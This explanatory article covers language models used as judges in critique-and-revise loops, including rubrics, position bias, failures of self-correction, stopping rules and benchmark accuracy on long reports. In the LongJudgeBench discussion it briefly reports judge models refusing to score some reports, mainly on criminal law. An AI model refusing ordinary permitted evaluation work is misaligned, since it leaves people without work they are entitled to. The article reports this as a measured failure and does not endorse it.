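# Language models as judges in critique-and-revise loops, and how far to trust them on long technical documents

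## What does it mean for a language model to judge a document?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to respond to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When someone asks a language model to score, compare, rank or criticise a piece of writing, the model acts as a judge. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use judges to evaluate other models' answers and to produce the rewards with which they train those models, and conference organisers have started to use them on scientific papers. In a critique-and-revise loop, the judge's comments go to a second model, the writer, which redrafts the text and submits it for another round. How far anyone should trust the resulting text depends largely on the judge.

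### What goes in and what comes out

Every judge consists of a model and a written instruction, called the judge prompt. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) count each pairing of a model and a prompt as a separate judge. This makes sense because they found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model. The prompt can be short. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) scored chatbot answers with a few sentences telling the model to be impartial, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10.

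A survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), *LLMs-as-Judges*, puts the general case into one line, here with J for the judge:

(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)

The inputs are the text X, the type of evaluation T (one text alone, two together, or several), the set of criteria C, and an optional reference R for comparison. The outputs are the result Y, which may be a score, a preference, a ranking or a label such as "pass"; an explanation E of that result; and feedback F, meaning suggestions for improving the text. Many judges return only some of these outputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also includes the original assignment among the inputs, which matters for reports because a judge can't tell whether a report answers its question without seeing the question.

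A small example helps with the rest. Suppose an engineer has two versions of the methods section of a technical report on a temperature sensor:

- Version A: "We took 30 readings and averaged them."
- Version B: "We took 30 readings at each of five temperatures, recalibrated the sensor before each set, and report means with standard deviations."

The engineer could simply ask a judge how good each version is, and leave the model to decide what "good" means. A rubric removes some of that freedom. It is a written list of criteria that the judge must apply, often with a weight for each. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common scheme in which the judge returns true or false for every criterion, and a formula turns the answers into a score:

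score = (sum of the weights of all criteria marked true) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for stating the number of readings, 2 for explaining the calibration and 2 for reporting the spread of the measurements. Version A scores 3 out of 7, or 0.43, and version B scores 7 out of 7, or 1.0. A criterion can also describe a fault and carry a negative weight. If "claims more precision than the sensor has" counts for −2, and version A does this, its score drops to 1 out of 7.

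Some rubrics describe what each possible score means, and the order in which they list the scores can affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the list, with some leaning towards the first and others towards the last. Running the judge a few times with the options shuffled reduced the error for most models.

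A reference is a correct answer or an expert-written text that the judge receives along with the text under review. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of a reference by having GPT-4, then the strongest public model, grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate step and its solution was added to the grading prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but seeing the wrong answers led it to make mistakes. A technical report rarely has an answer key, so the nearest substitute is usually an expert's report on the same question. This is a looser standard because a good report can legitimately differ from the expert's in many ways.

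### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one text at a time. It might give version A 5 out of 10 and, in a separate call, give version B 8. In pairwise judging, it sees both versions together and returns "B is better", "A is better" or a tie. In listwise judging, it sees a whole set at once. If the engineer writes a version C, the judge might return the ranking B, C, A.

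The suitable format depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether a section is fit to publish needs an absolute standard, and a preference for B over A does not supply one, since both may be bad. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pointwise scoring with uses such as rubric-based grading and educational feedback. Zheng and colleagues point out that pointwise scoring may miss subtle differences between texts, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

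Pairwise judging handles subtle differences better, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten drafts make 45. It is also prone to position bias, where the verdict changes only because the order of the texts does. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, the verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only when the same answer won both times. Listwise judging avoids the growing number of pairs, but every text must fit into one prompt, which limits its use when each text is a long report.

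Li and colleagues warn that a judge's scores are often inconsistent with its direct comparisons. A judge may give one text 5 and another 4, and then not prefer the first when comparing the two. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. So if a report's score rises from 6 to 7 after revision, the same judge would not necessarily pick the new version over the old one.

### Why researchers turned to judges

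Careful human reading is slow. In a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. That is nine and a half minutes per criticism, not counting the time taken to write the reviews. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence, needed more than 28,000 committee members for its 2026 edition. The organisers also added one AI review for each of 22,977 papers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper.

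Automatic measures that need little computation existed long before language-model judges, but they measure how similar a text is to a reference text. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. If the reference is "We recalibrated the sensor before each set of readings," inserting "never" after "We" reverses the meaning but leaves nearly all the words matching. There is almost no overlap with "Fresh calibration preceded every measurement series," even though it means the same thing as the reference. Later measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. Biskupski and Kleber find even these too crude for the free-form text that language models write, and a similarity score comes with no explanation.

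### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The paper by Zheng and colleagues did more than any other to win acceptance for language models as judges. Its test set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from travel writing to algebra. Six chatbots answered them. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

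The 80% figure leaves out ties. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with humans in 85% of cases, and humans agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore matched the level of agreement between humans on this task, although that level was not very high.

There are several reasons not to apply the figure to long documents, the most obvious being length. Chen and colleagues calculated that MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the texts in their own 2026 test set average about 9,250, nearly fifty times as many. Unlike a short answer, a long document also has to cover its subtopics in enough depth and keep its sections consistent. For example, a sample size in the methods has to match the one in a results table twenty pages later.

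How often a model judge agrees with humans also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. In MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and humans ranged from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Successive drafts of one report are usually close in quality, which puts them at the low end of that range even before accounting for their length.

Finally, the human voters recorded which answer they preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and a judge running on GPT-4o scored only 56.57%. Those answers were still short, averaging under 450 tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. But newer judges have also fallen short of the 80% on long texts. In Chen and colleagues' tests,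 the best of 32 combinations of model and setting reached 67%.

### Verdicts, errors and advice

Judging a document can mean giving an overall verdict, finding specific errors or giving advice that improves the text. Evidence that a language model does one of these well is only weak evidence that it does the others well.

Most earlier tests of AI reviewers compared their overall scores or accept-or-reject decisions with human ones. Kim and colleagues object that two reviewers can both reject a paper without sharing a single criticism, and that human verdicts are themselves an unreliable standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, and one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Kim and colleagues therefore had experts rate each criticism separately. The experts first decided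 whether it was correct, then, if so, whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence.

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of critiques with their quality. The critiques were of solutions to reasoning problems and came from an existing benchmark, which counted a critique as good whenever its verdict ("correct" or "incorrect") was right. Human raters then read the critiques themselves. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but almost a third of those critiques were of low quality, and most of the critiques with a wrong verdict were of high quality. These problems have a single right answer, which a report usually lacks, so there is little reason to expect verdict and quality to match more closely in critiques of reports.

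A language model can also find a fault without knowing how to fix it. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, ran four AI reviewers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 72 graduate student projects in statistics and compared the results with reviews by fellow students that the instructor had checked. The AI reviewers caught technical errors that the humans had overlooked, including code that ran without errors but computed the wrong quantity. But all four missed 271 issues that humans had raised, many of them about interpretation or the line of argument. Forty of the 271 concerned the specific change that would improve a student's model. In those cases, the AI reviewers noticed that the model failed but did not propose a workable fix.

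The AAAI pilot had more favourable results. Authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for spotting technical errors and suggesting improvements to the research design, though they found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues. However, Biswas and colleagues' survey recorded what volunteers thought of the suggestions when they read them, and a suggestion can sound useful without improving the paper. The pilot also provides no evidence about verdicts, because the AI reviews carried no scores or recommendations.

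Testing advice requires following it through to the revised text. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) separates three checks: whether the criticism identifies a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it, and whether that aspect of the text then improves. Without this separation, a vague comment gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause, and a precise comment gets blamed for the writer's poor revision. Good advice also focuses on the faults that matter, because a list of forty true but trivial faults could leave a writer worse off than a list of three serious ones. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) counts judgments about scientific importance as part of critique, alongside error detection.

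### The basic rates

To measure how well a judge finds errors, researchers often plant known mistakes or omissions in a sound document and count how many the judge reports. For a judge that passes or fails whole texts, they compare its decisions with the right ones. Four rates cover most of what follows from such tests:

- The **detection rate** is the share of planted errors that the judge finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71, a detection rate of 71%.
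- The **false-alarm share** is the share of the judge's reported problems that are not real problems. If a judge lists twelve problems in a report and four of them are imaginary, the share is one third.
- The **acceptance rate on good work** is the share of texts deserving a pass that the judge passes.
- The **rejection rate on bad work** is the share of texts deserving to fail that the judge fails.

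A detection rate means little without the share of objections that are false alarms, because a judge that objects to every sentence will catch every planted error. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell from the 71% how many mistaken objections an author would have to read to find the real errors.

Many papers use "true positive" and "false positive" instead, but the meanings reverse from one study to the next. In *SLMJury* (2026), a false positive is a wrong solution that the judge accepts. For Litvak, it is a complaint about something that was not wrong. A high false-positive rate therefore means that the judge is too lenient in the first paper and too harsh in the second.

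A judge's pass rate on sound work also needs to be kept separate from its fail rate on flawed work. If 80 of 100 methods sections are sound and 20 are flawed, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time but catches none of the flawed sections. A judge that passes 72 of the sound sections and fails 10 of the flawed ones has only slightly higher agreement, 82%, but catches half of the flawed sections. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which correct for the agreement expected by chance, show that the first judge does no better than chance. An editor still needs the separate rates to know what share of flawed sections will get through.

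## How does a critique-and-revise loop work, step by step?

A critique-and-revise loop is an ordinary computer program that calls language models in a set order. The models write, comment and score. The program carries text between them, counts the rounds and decides which version to keep. Most loops are some variant of this procedure:

1. The writer receives the assignment and produces a first draft.
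2. The judge reads the current version, together with the assignment and usually a rubric.
3. The judge returns comments, a score or both.
4. The writer receives the comments and produces a revised version.
5. The program accepts the revision or rolls back to the version before it. Many loops skip this step and accept every revision.
6. If a stopping rule applies, the program returns a version. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

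Suppose the engineer with the temperature sensor runs two rounds on a short results paragraph. The writer has the table of measurements. The program accepts a revision if it scores higher than the last version, and it stops when the score reaches 8 out of 10.

| Version | Text | Score | Judge's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "On average, the sensor was off by 0.4 °C. It read low at 50 °C, possibly because its housing had not warmed up fully." | 6 | "The first sentence gives no measure of spread." |
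| After round 1 | "On average, the sensor was off by 0.4 °C (standard deviation 0.1 °C). It read low at 50 °C, possibly because its housing had not warmed up fully." | 7 | "The second sentence is vague. State the cause." |
| After round 2 | "On average, the sensor was off by 0.4 °C (standard deviation 0.1 °C). It read low at 50 °C because its housing had not warmed up fully." | 8 | None |

Round 1 fixes a real fault. The writer adds the missing figure from the table and leaves the rest of the paragraph unchanged. Round 2 damages a correct sentence by removing "possibly". Nobody had tested the explanation about the housing, so the report now presents a guess as a finding. The change came from the critique by the judge, which then scored the revision higher, so the program accepted it. A rollback rule that relies on the same judge can't prevent this kind of damage.

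### Three loops from 2023

Three papers from 2023 set the pattern for later loops. They differ mainly in where the feedback comes from.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with a separate prompt for each step and up to four rounds. The prompts included examples of good feedback, which pointed to a particular phrase and proposed a concrete change. The loop worked well on tasks such as writing dialogue replies, but it barely helped with school mathematics, where GPT-4 went from solving 92.9% of problems to 93.1%. The model usually failed to notice errors. For 94% of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own answer was "everything looks good".

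In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), most verdicts come from outside the model. After each attempt at a task, an evaluator decides whether it succeeded. If it failed, a language model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the writer starts again with the note in its prompt. The evaluator varies with the task. For an agent moving objects around a simulated household, it can be a simple rule that detects when the agent is repeating itself. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it compares the answer with the correct one.

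In *CRITIC*, by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), the model writes its own criticism, but only after using a search engine or running code. The paper also tested the loop without these tools, and on HotpotQA nearly all of the improvement came from the search results. ChatGPT answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before revision, 33.1% after revising without search, and 40.3% after revising with it.

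### Can a model correct itself?

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains depended on help that a real user would not have. In question-answering tests of Reflexion and a similar system, the loop stopped as soon as the answer was correct, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

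They also found a problem with one of Self-Refine's tasks, in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, and only the feedback made this explicit. Self-Refine had raised coverage to 67.0% of the concepts. With a clearer initial prompt, the model covered 81.8% in its first draft, and revision reduced this to 75.1%. So anyone testing a loop should first put the full rubric into the writer's original instructions.

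A loop should also beat other uses of the same number of model calls. When Huang and colleagues had copies of a model criticise each other's answers, accuracy reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Voting is hard to apply to reports, because no two will be the same.

Research since then has mostly supported the negative finding. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompting a model to criticise itself succeeded on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale extra training. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do some checking without being prompted. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that they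 go back over earlier steps even when no error has surfaced, which ordinary models rarely do.

For many tasks, the hard part seems to be knowing what to fix. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. An answer passed only if it met them all. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find its own faults, its pass rate rose only from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns. When it was shown the full checklist, the rate reached 75.8%, and when it was given a list of the items it had failed, the rate reached 94.7%. The last figure overstates how well the loop works, since the same checklist supplied both the feedback and the final grade. Even so, the model could evidently make most of the changes once it knew what they were. Madaan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 35 failed revisions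 of code and mathematics, where bad feedback accounted for 94% of the failures and the writer's mishandling of good feedback for only 6%.

The strongest models of 2026 rarely fail to carry out exact instructions. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with a program that listed every remaining fault in a short text, such as a missing word or the wrong length. Within eight revisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest of the 19 models, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. When the writer is a strong model, the judge is therefore more likely to be the weak point, although a wrong word count is much easier to correct than a weak argument.

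False criticism is particularly harmful when the first draft is good. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models reviewed their own answers to materials science questions, making 342 answers worse and 233 better. Where a right answer became wrong, the cause in 69.6% of cases was that the model had criticised something correct. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the net effect. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils, and *a* is the share of answers that were right to begin with:

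change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate

Suppose revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If half the answers were right at the start, accuracy rises by 17.5 percentage points. If 90% were right, it falls by half a point, because there are few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. In Zhang's tests of 29 models with downloadable weights, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The same arithmetic applies loosely to the sentences of a report, most of which are presumably sound before revision.

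### One model or two, and what each one sees

Using one model as both writer and judge is simple, but a model that missed a fault while writing may well miss it again while judging. *WinSyn* (2026), a system that generates question-answering tests for businesses, uses different prompts and, where possible, separate calls for the writer and the critic, to make a model less likely to endorse its own output. Two calls to the same model still share that model's gaps in knowledge, so a judge from another developer may be safer. Drafting and revising can also be given to different models. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a general scheme in which one model drafts, another criticises and a third revises.

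Loops also differ in how much of their history they include in the models' prompts. Self-Refine gives the writer every earlier draft and comment to help it avoid repeating mistakes, but gives the judge only the latest draft. Reflexion keeps only the last one to three notes. The difference is large for long documents. In the fourth round of Self-Refine, the writer's prompt would include about 40,000 tokens of drafts for a 10,000-token report.

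A long history can also keep a weak writer stuck. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 79% to 90% of failed loops, depending on the task, produced an exact copy of an earlier draft. Deleting the history raised two small models' chances of escaping the repetition on the next try by 42 and 49 percentage points, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. A judge with no history may give feedback in round 3 that contradicts its feedback from round 1. Showing it its earlier comments would at least let it check whether the writer acted on them.

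### Comments, scores and rollback

Many loops ask the judge for both a score and comments. The program uses the score to decide whether to continue, since it can't easily compare comments across versions. The comments are for the writer, who can't tell from a score what to change.

Specific comments work better than general ones, though how much better depends on the task. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making code faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) compared revisions based on experts' written comments with revisions based on their votes. Of the experts who chose a comment-based revision as the best version, 52% thought it needed no further work, against 41% of those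 who chose a vote-based one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Self-Refine normally replaces each version with the next and returns the last one. The last version may not be the best, because a revision can improve one quality and worsen another, as Madaan and colleagues saw when they had their model create acronyms. For such tasks, they had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to choose which version to return.

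A stricter loop accepts a revision only if it is better than the current version. The simplest test compares their scores, but making one sentence worse may not change the overall score of a twenty-page report. The judge could instead compare the two versions side by side, or check a list of the changed sentences. In the sensor example, a judge shown the change from "possibly because" to "because" would have good reason to require evidence.

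The program can also decide beforehand whether a text needs revising, to avoid unnecessary revisions. Zhang tested this with a small classifier based on signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% for the first answers, 72.3% when the model revised all of them, and 86.0% when the classifier chose which to revise. With another model and task, however, using the classifier meant missing a gain of almost 28 points that revising everything would have brought. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

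If the program keeps a score for every version, it can return the highest-scoring one instead of the last. Scores contain some random error, though, so the highest of six scores is likely to be somewhat too high.

### When to stop

A loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the judge approves, when the score passes a threshold, or when the score or the text stops changing. A fixed limit ignores the text, but it guarantees that the loop ends, so loops that use another rule usually have one as a backup.

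Most of the change happens in the early rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly refines a text, it changes a lot at first and then very little, and the paper recommends stopping once the changes are small enough. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), scores rose only slowly after the third round between a writer and an editor. But a text can stop changing before it is good. When the models in *RefineBench* could choose when to stop, they typically did so around the third or fourth turn, while most answers still failed the checklist. One version of Self-Refine in *ATLAS* (2026) prevents early approval by forbidding the critic to accept anything until there are two revised drafts.

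*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, June 2026) compared several stopping rules on the same drafts. A writer answered HotpotQA questions from about four passages of text, and a critic commented on each draft, for up to six rounds. The writer, the critic and a separate judge that scored the drafts for quality all used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Shrivastava generated the six drafts for each question once, then worked out where each rule would have stopped.

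The full rule ended the loop if the critic approved, if the draft's meaning had barely changed for two rounds running, or if its quality score failed to rise. Measuring the change in meaning was almost free, because a small program did it by comparing numerical representations of the drafts. The quality score required the judge in every round. There were five simple baselines: stopping after one, three or six rounds, stopping when the critic approved, and stopping at random. Shrivastava also tried the change-in-meaning test alone, and an "oracle" that looked at all the scores afterwards and picked the best draft. These were the main results on 60 test questions:

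| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| One round (first draft) | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.670 |
| Meaning stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Full rule | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Oracle | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

The full rule stopped after 2.4 rounds on average but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six, because the judge used more tokens than the skipped rounds saved. The answers were no better, even though the judge had access to the correct answer when scoring, which would not happen in normal use. The critic did not help either, because it never approved a draft early. The first draft scored highest of all the practical options, although its lead over six rounds could be due to chance.

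The oracle's result suggests that one of the six drafts was often clearly better than the rest, and that none of the practical rules selected it. But the oracle chose drafts using the same noisy scores used to measure its success, so part of its advantage is luck.

Shrivastava warns that HotpotQA answers are short and that one draft is often enough, so later rounds may help more on a long report. Judging could also take relatively less compute there, since a single call can return both the critic's comments and the judge's scores, which Shrivastava's loop generated in separate calls.

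## How closely do judges match experts on long documents?

When a loop revises a report, the judge has to assess the whole document, including problems that no single paragraph reveals. Suppose the summary of the engineer's report gives the sensor's average error as 0.4 °C, and an appendix thirty pages later lists the reference thermometer as accurate only to 0.5 °C. The summary then claims more than the measurements can support, but a judge will detect this only if it connects the two passages, because each looks fine alone.

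The judge must check consistency and coverage, and also decide whether the sections are in a sensible order and whether the report answers the client's question. That question is easy to forget among thousands of words of relevant background.

Until recently, tests of judges rarely included long documents. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier test sets, with average text lengths from 94 to 446 tokens. Their own test set, LongJudgeBench (June 2026), compares judges with human experts on texts that average about 9,250 tokens.

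### What LongJudgeBench contains

The test uses 1,944 judging tasks from six datasets. Two of the datasets consist of reports by "deep-research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find.

- **DeepResearch Bench** has 200 Chinese reports on questions of PhD-level difficulty. Three experts scored each report for coverage, insight, readability and how well it followed the instructions.
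- **RealDeepResearch** has 640 reports in Chinese and English, with their tables and figures in place. Two annotators scored each one for logical structure, presentation and bias, without checking every fact.
- **SurGE** has four literature surveys on each of 41 computer science topics, one by humans and three by machines. Experts ranked the four for structure and, separately, for content.
- **WritingPreferenceBench** has 263 pairs of creative texts, with the version that trained evaluators preferred.
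- **VerifyBench** has 316 answers with long chains of reasoning. The label records whether the final answer is correct.
- **MA** has 90 comparisons of AI-written medical reviews. Eight annotators with medical backgrounds decided which review showed more insight.

The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B in two modes, with and without "thinking" before the verdict. Each was tested with plain instructions, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both a rubric and a reference. Of the 32 combinations of judge and setting, Qwen3-Max with a reference had the highest average accuracy, at 67.2%. The mean across all 32 was 56.3%, and only 12 exceeded 60%.

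The table shows accuracy in each setting, averaged over the eight judges. The bottom row excludes WritingPreferenceBench, which has no suitable references, to keep the four settings comparable.

| Dataset | Mean length (tokens) | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 18,000 | 54.5% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 10,100 | 40.5% | 47.8% | 40.9% | 46.5% |
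| SurGE, structure | 28,800 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 28,800 | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 3,500 | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 3,100 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | 4,800 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Average without creative writing | | 52.4% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 57.8% |

### What an accuracy of 50% means

For every dataset except VerifyBench, accuracy is measured on pairs of reports on the same question, one of which the experts rated higher. The judge is right if it puts the same report ahead, whether by scoring the two separately, ranking them or choosing between them directly. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of right verdicts for each question and then average over the questions. For VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of answers that the judge correctly labels as right or wrong.

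Pairs that the experts tied do not count. The judge counts as wrong if it ties a pair that the experts did not, or if its run produces no verdict. Some runs failed because the prompt was too long for the model, especially when it contained both a rubric and a reference. In others, the model refused to give a score, mainly for reports on criminal law.

Chen and colleagues describe the overall mean as only slightly above the 50% that random choice would give. This comparison understates how often judges are right when they pick a winner, because ties and refusals lower a judge's accuracy and random choice produces neither. Suppose a judge scores 100 pairs, gives equal scores in 25 of them, and ranks the right report higher in 50 of the other 75. Its accuracy is 50%, but it is right in two-thirds of the pairs where it picks a winner.

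The rank correlations suggest that tied scores account for much of the low accuracy of some judges. On RealDeepResearch, Qwen3-Max with plain instructions had an accuracy of only 41.3%, but its scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the experts' scores, where guessing would give about 0 and perfect agreement 1. GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 33.8% and a correlation of 0.37. Both judges tended to give higher scores to the reports that experts rated higher. Other poor results reflect real disagreement. When GPT-5.2 ranked the content of the SurGE surveys with a rubric, its accuracy was 20.3% and its correlation was −0.34, so it tended to reverse the experts' order.

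The treatment of ties can change a result a great deal. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, also count equal scores as wrong. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 53.1% of their cases when it scored each text separately and in 74.6% when it picked the best text directly. They attribute the difference to identical scores. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews, is more lenient in one respect, giving a judge half credit when the experts were neutral. The strict rule is reasonable for a critique-and-revise loop, because a tie doesn't help a program choose between two drafts.

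Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how high a judge can score. On DeepResearch Bench, agreement among the experts was 68.4%, while judges with a rubric averaged 70.8%. The comparison is rough because the judges had to match the average of three experts, which is a steadier target than any one expert. Still, the judges may have little room to improve on that dataset. They probably have more on RealDeepResearch, where the annotators agreed well and the judges did worst.

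### What rubrics and references change

References raised average accuracy more than rubrics did, but about three quarters of their gain came from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge only has to compare it with the answer under review. Without VerifyBench and the creative texts, the averages are 51.9% with plain instructions, 53.8% with a reference and 55.5% with a rubric, so rubrics helped more than references on reports and reviews.

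The rubric had its largest effect on DeepResearch Bench, where it also removed most of the differences between models. With plain instructions, accuracy ranged from 38% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Kimi-K2.6. With a rubric, all eight judges scored between 69% and 72%. Most likely, the weaker judges had been assessing different qualities from the ones the experts scored, until the rubric specified which to assess.

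However, the rubric made the average judge less accurate on survey content and medical insight. Chen and colleagues do not establish why. Insight may be hard to break down into criteria, and a judge that follows the rubric closely could miss what impressed the experts.

Giving the judge a reference as well as a rubric did not help much either, and on SurGE structure the combination was worse than plain instructions. Overlong prompts may be part of the reason, since the four surveys on a topic alone come to about 115,000 tokens.

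In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) also found that the material given to the judge mattered more, across seven public benchmarks, than the choice among three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. On two kinds of task, answers got worse when a system revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material they had to be consistent with. About a tenth of the source material provided almost all of the benefit. A judge of a long report might therefore do better with a few well-chosen passages from the sources than with the complete sources.

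Judges seem to match experts more closely on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three models judged whether 45 answers to legal research questions met 341 specific rubric items. Individual attorneys agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 83.4% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.644. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, had kappas between 0.708 and 0.726. They matched the majority at least as well as the attorneys did, even though each attorney's own vote counted towards that majority.

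Agreement also depends on the number of possible verdicts for each item. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 rubric judgments from 12 deep-research reports. All three agreed with the labels better when there were two possible verdicts, satisfied or not satisfied, than when there were three. Part of the difference arises because fewer options leave fewer ways to disagree.

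### Thinking, order and length

Thinking before answering lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over all datasets and settings from 57.5% to 52.4%, with the largest losses on SurGE, where the inputs were longest. It did raise accuracy on RealDeepResearch from 37.0% to 45.8% and on creative writing from 61.1% to 63.8%. These results come from one fairly small model. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the much stronger GPT-5.6 chose the better of two answers about long source texts in about 82% of cases with reasoning and 81% without. The sources ran to as many as 64,000 tokens, but judging answers about them is easier than judging a document of that length.

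Many verdicts also depended on which text came first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the creative texts, with plain instructions, GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0% and Kimi-K2.6 on only 10.6%. On the medical reviews, the rates ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without thinking to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

More consistent judges were not always more accurate. Qwen3-32B with thinking contradicted itself twice as often as Kimi-K2.6, but it agreed with the human preference on 63.9% of the creative pairs, compared with 55.9% for Kimi-K2.6. A judge that always picks the first text would score exactly 50%, because accuracy is averaged over both orders of the texts.

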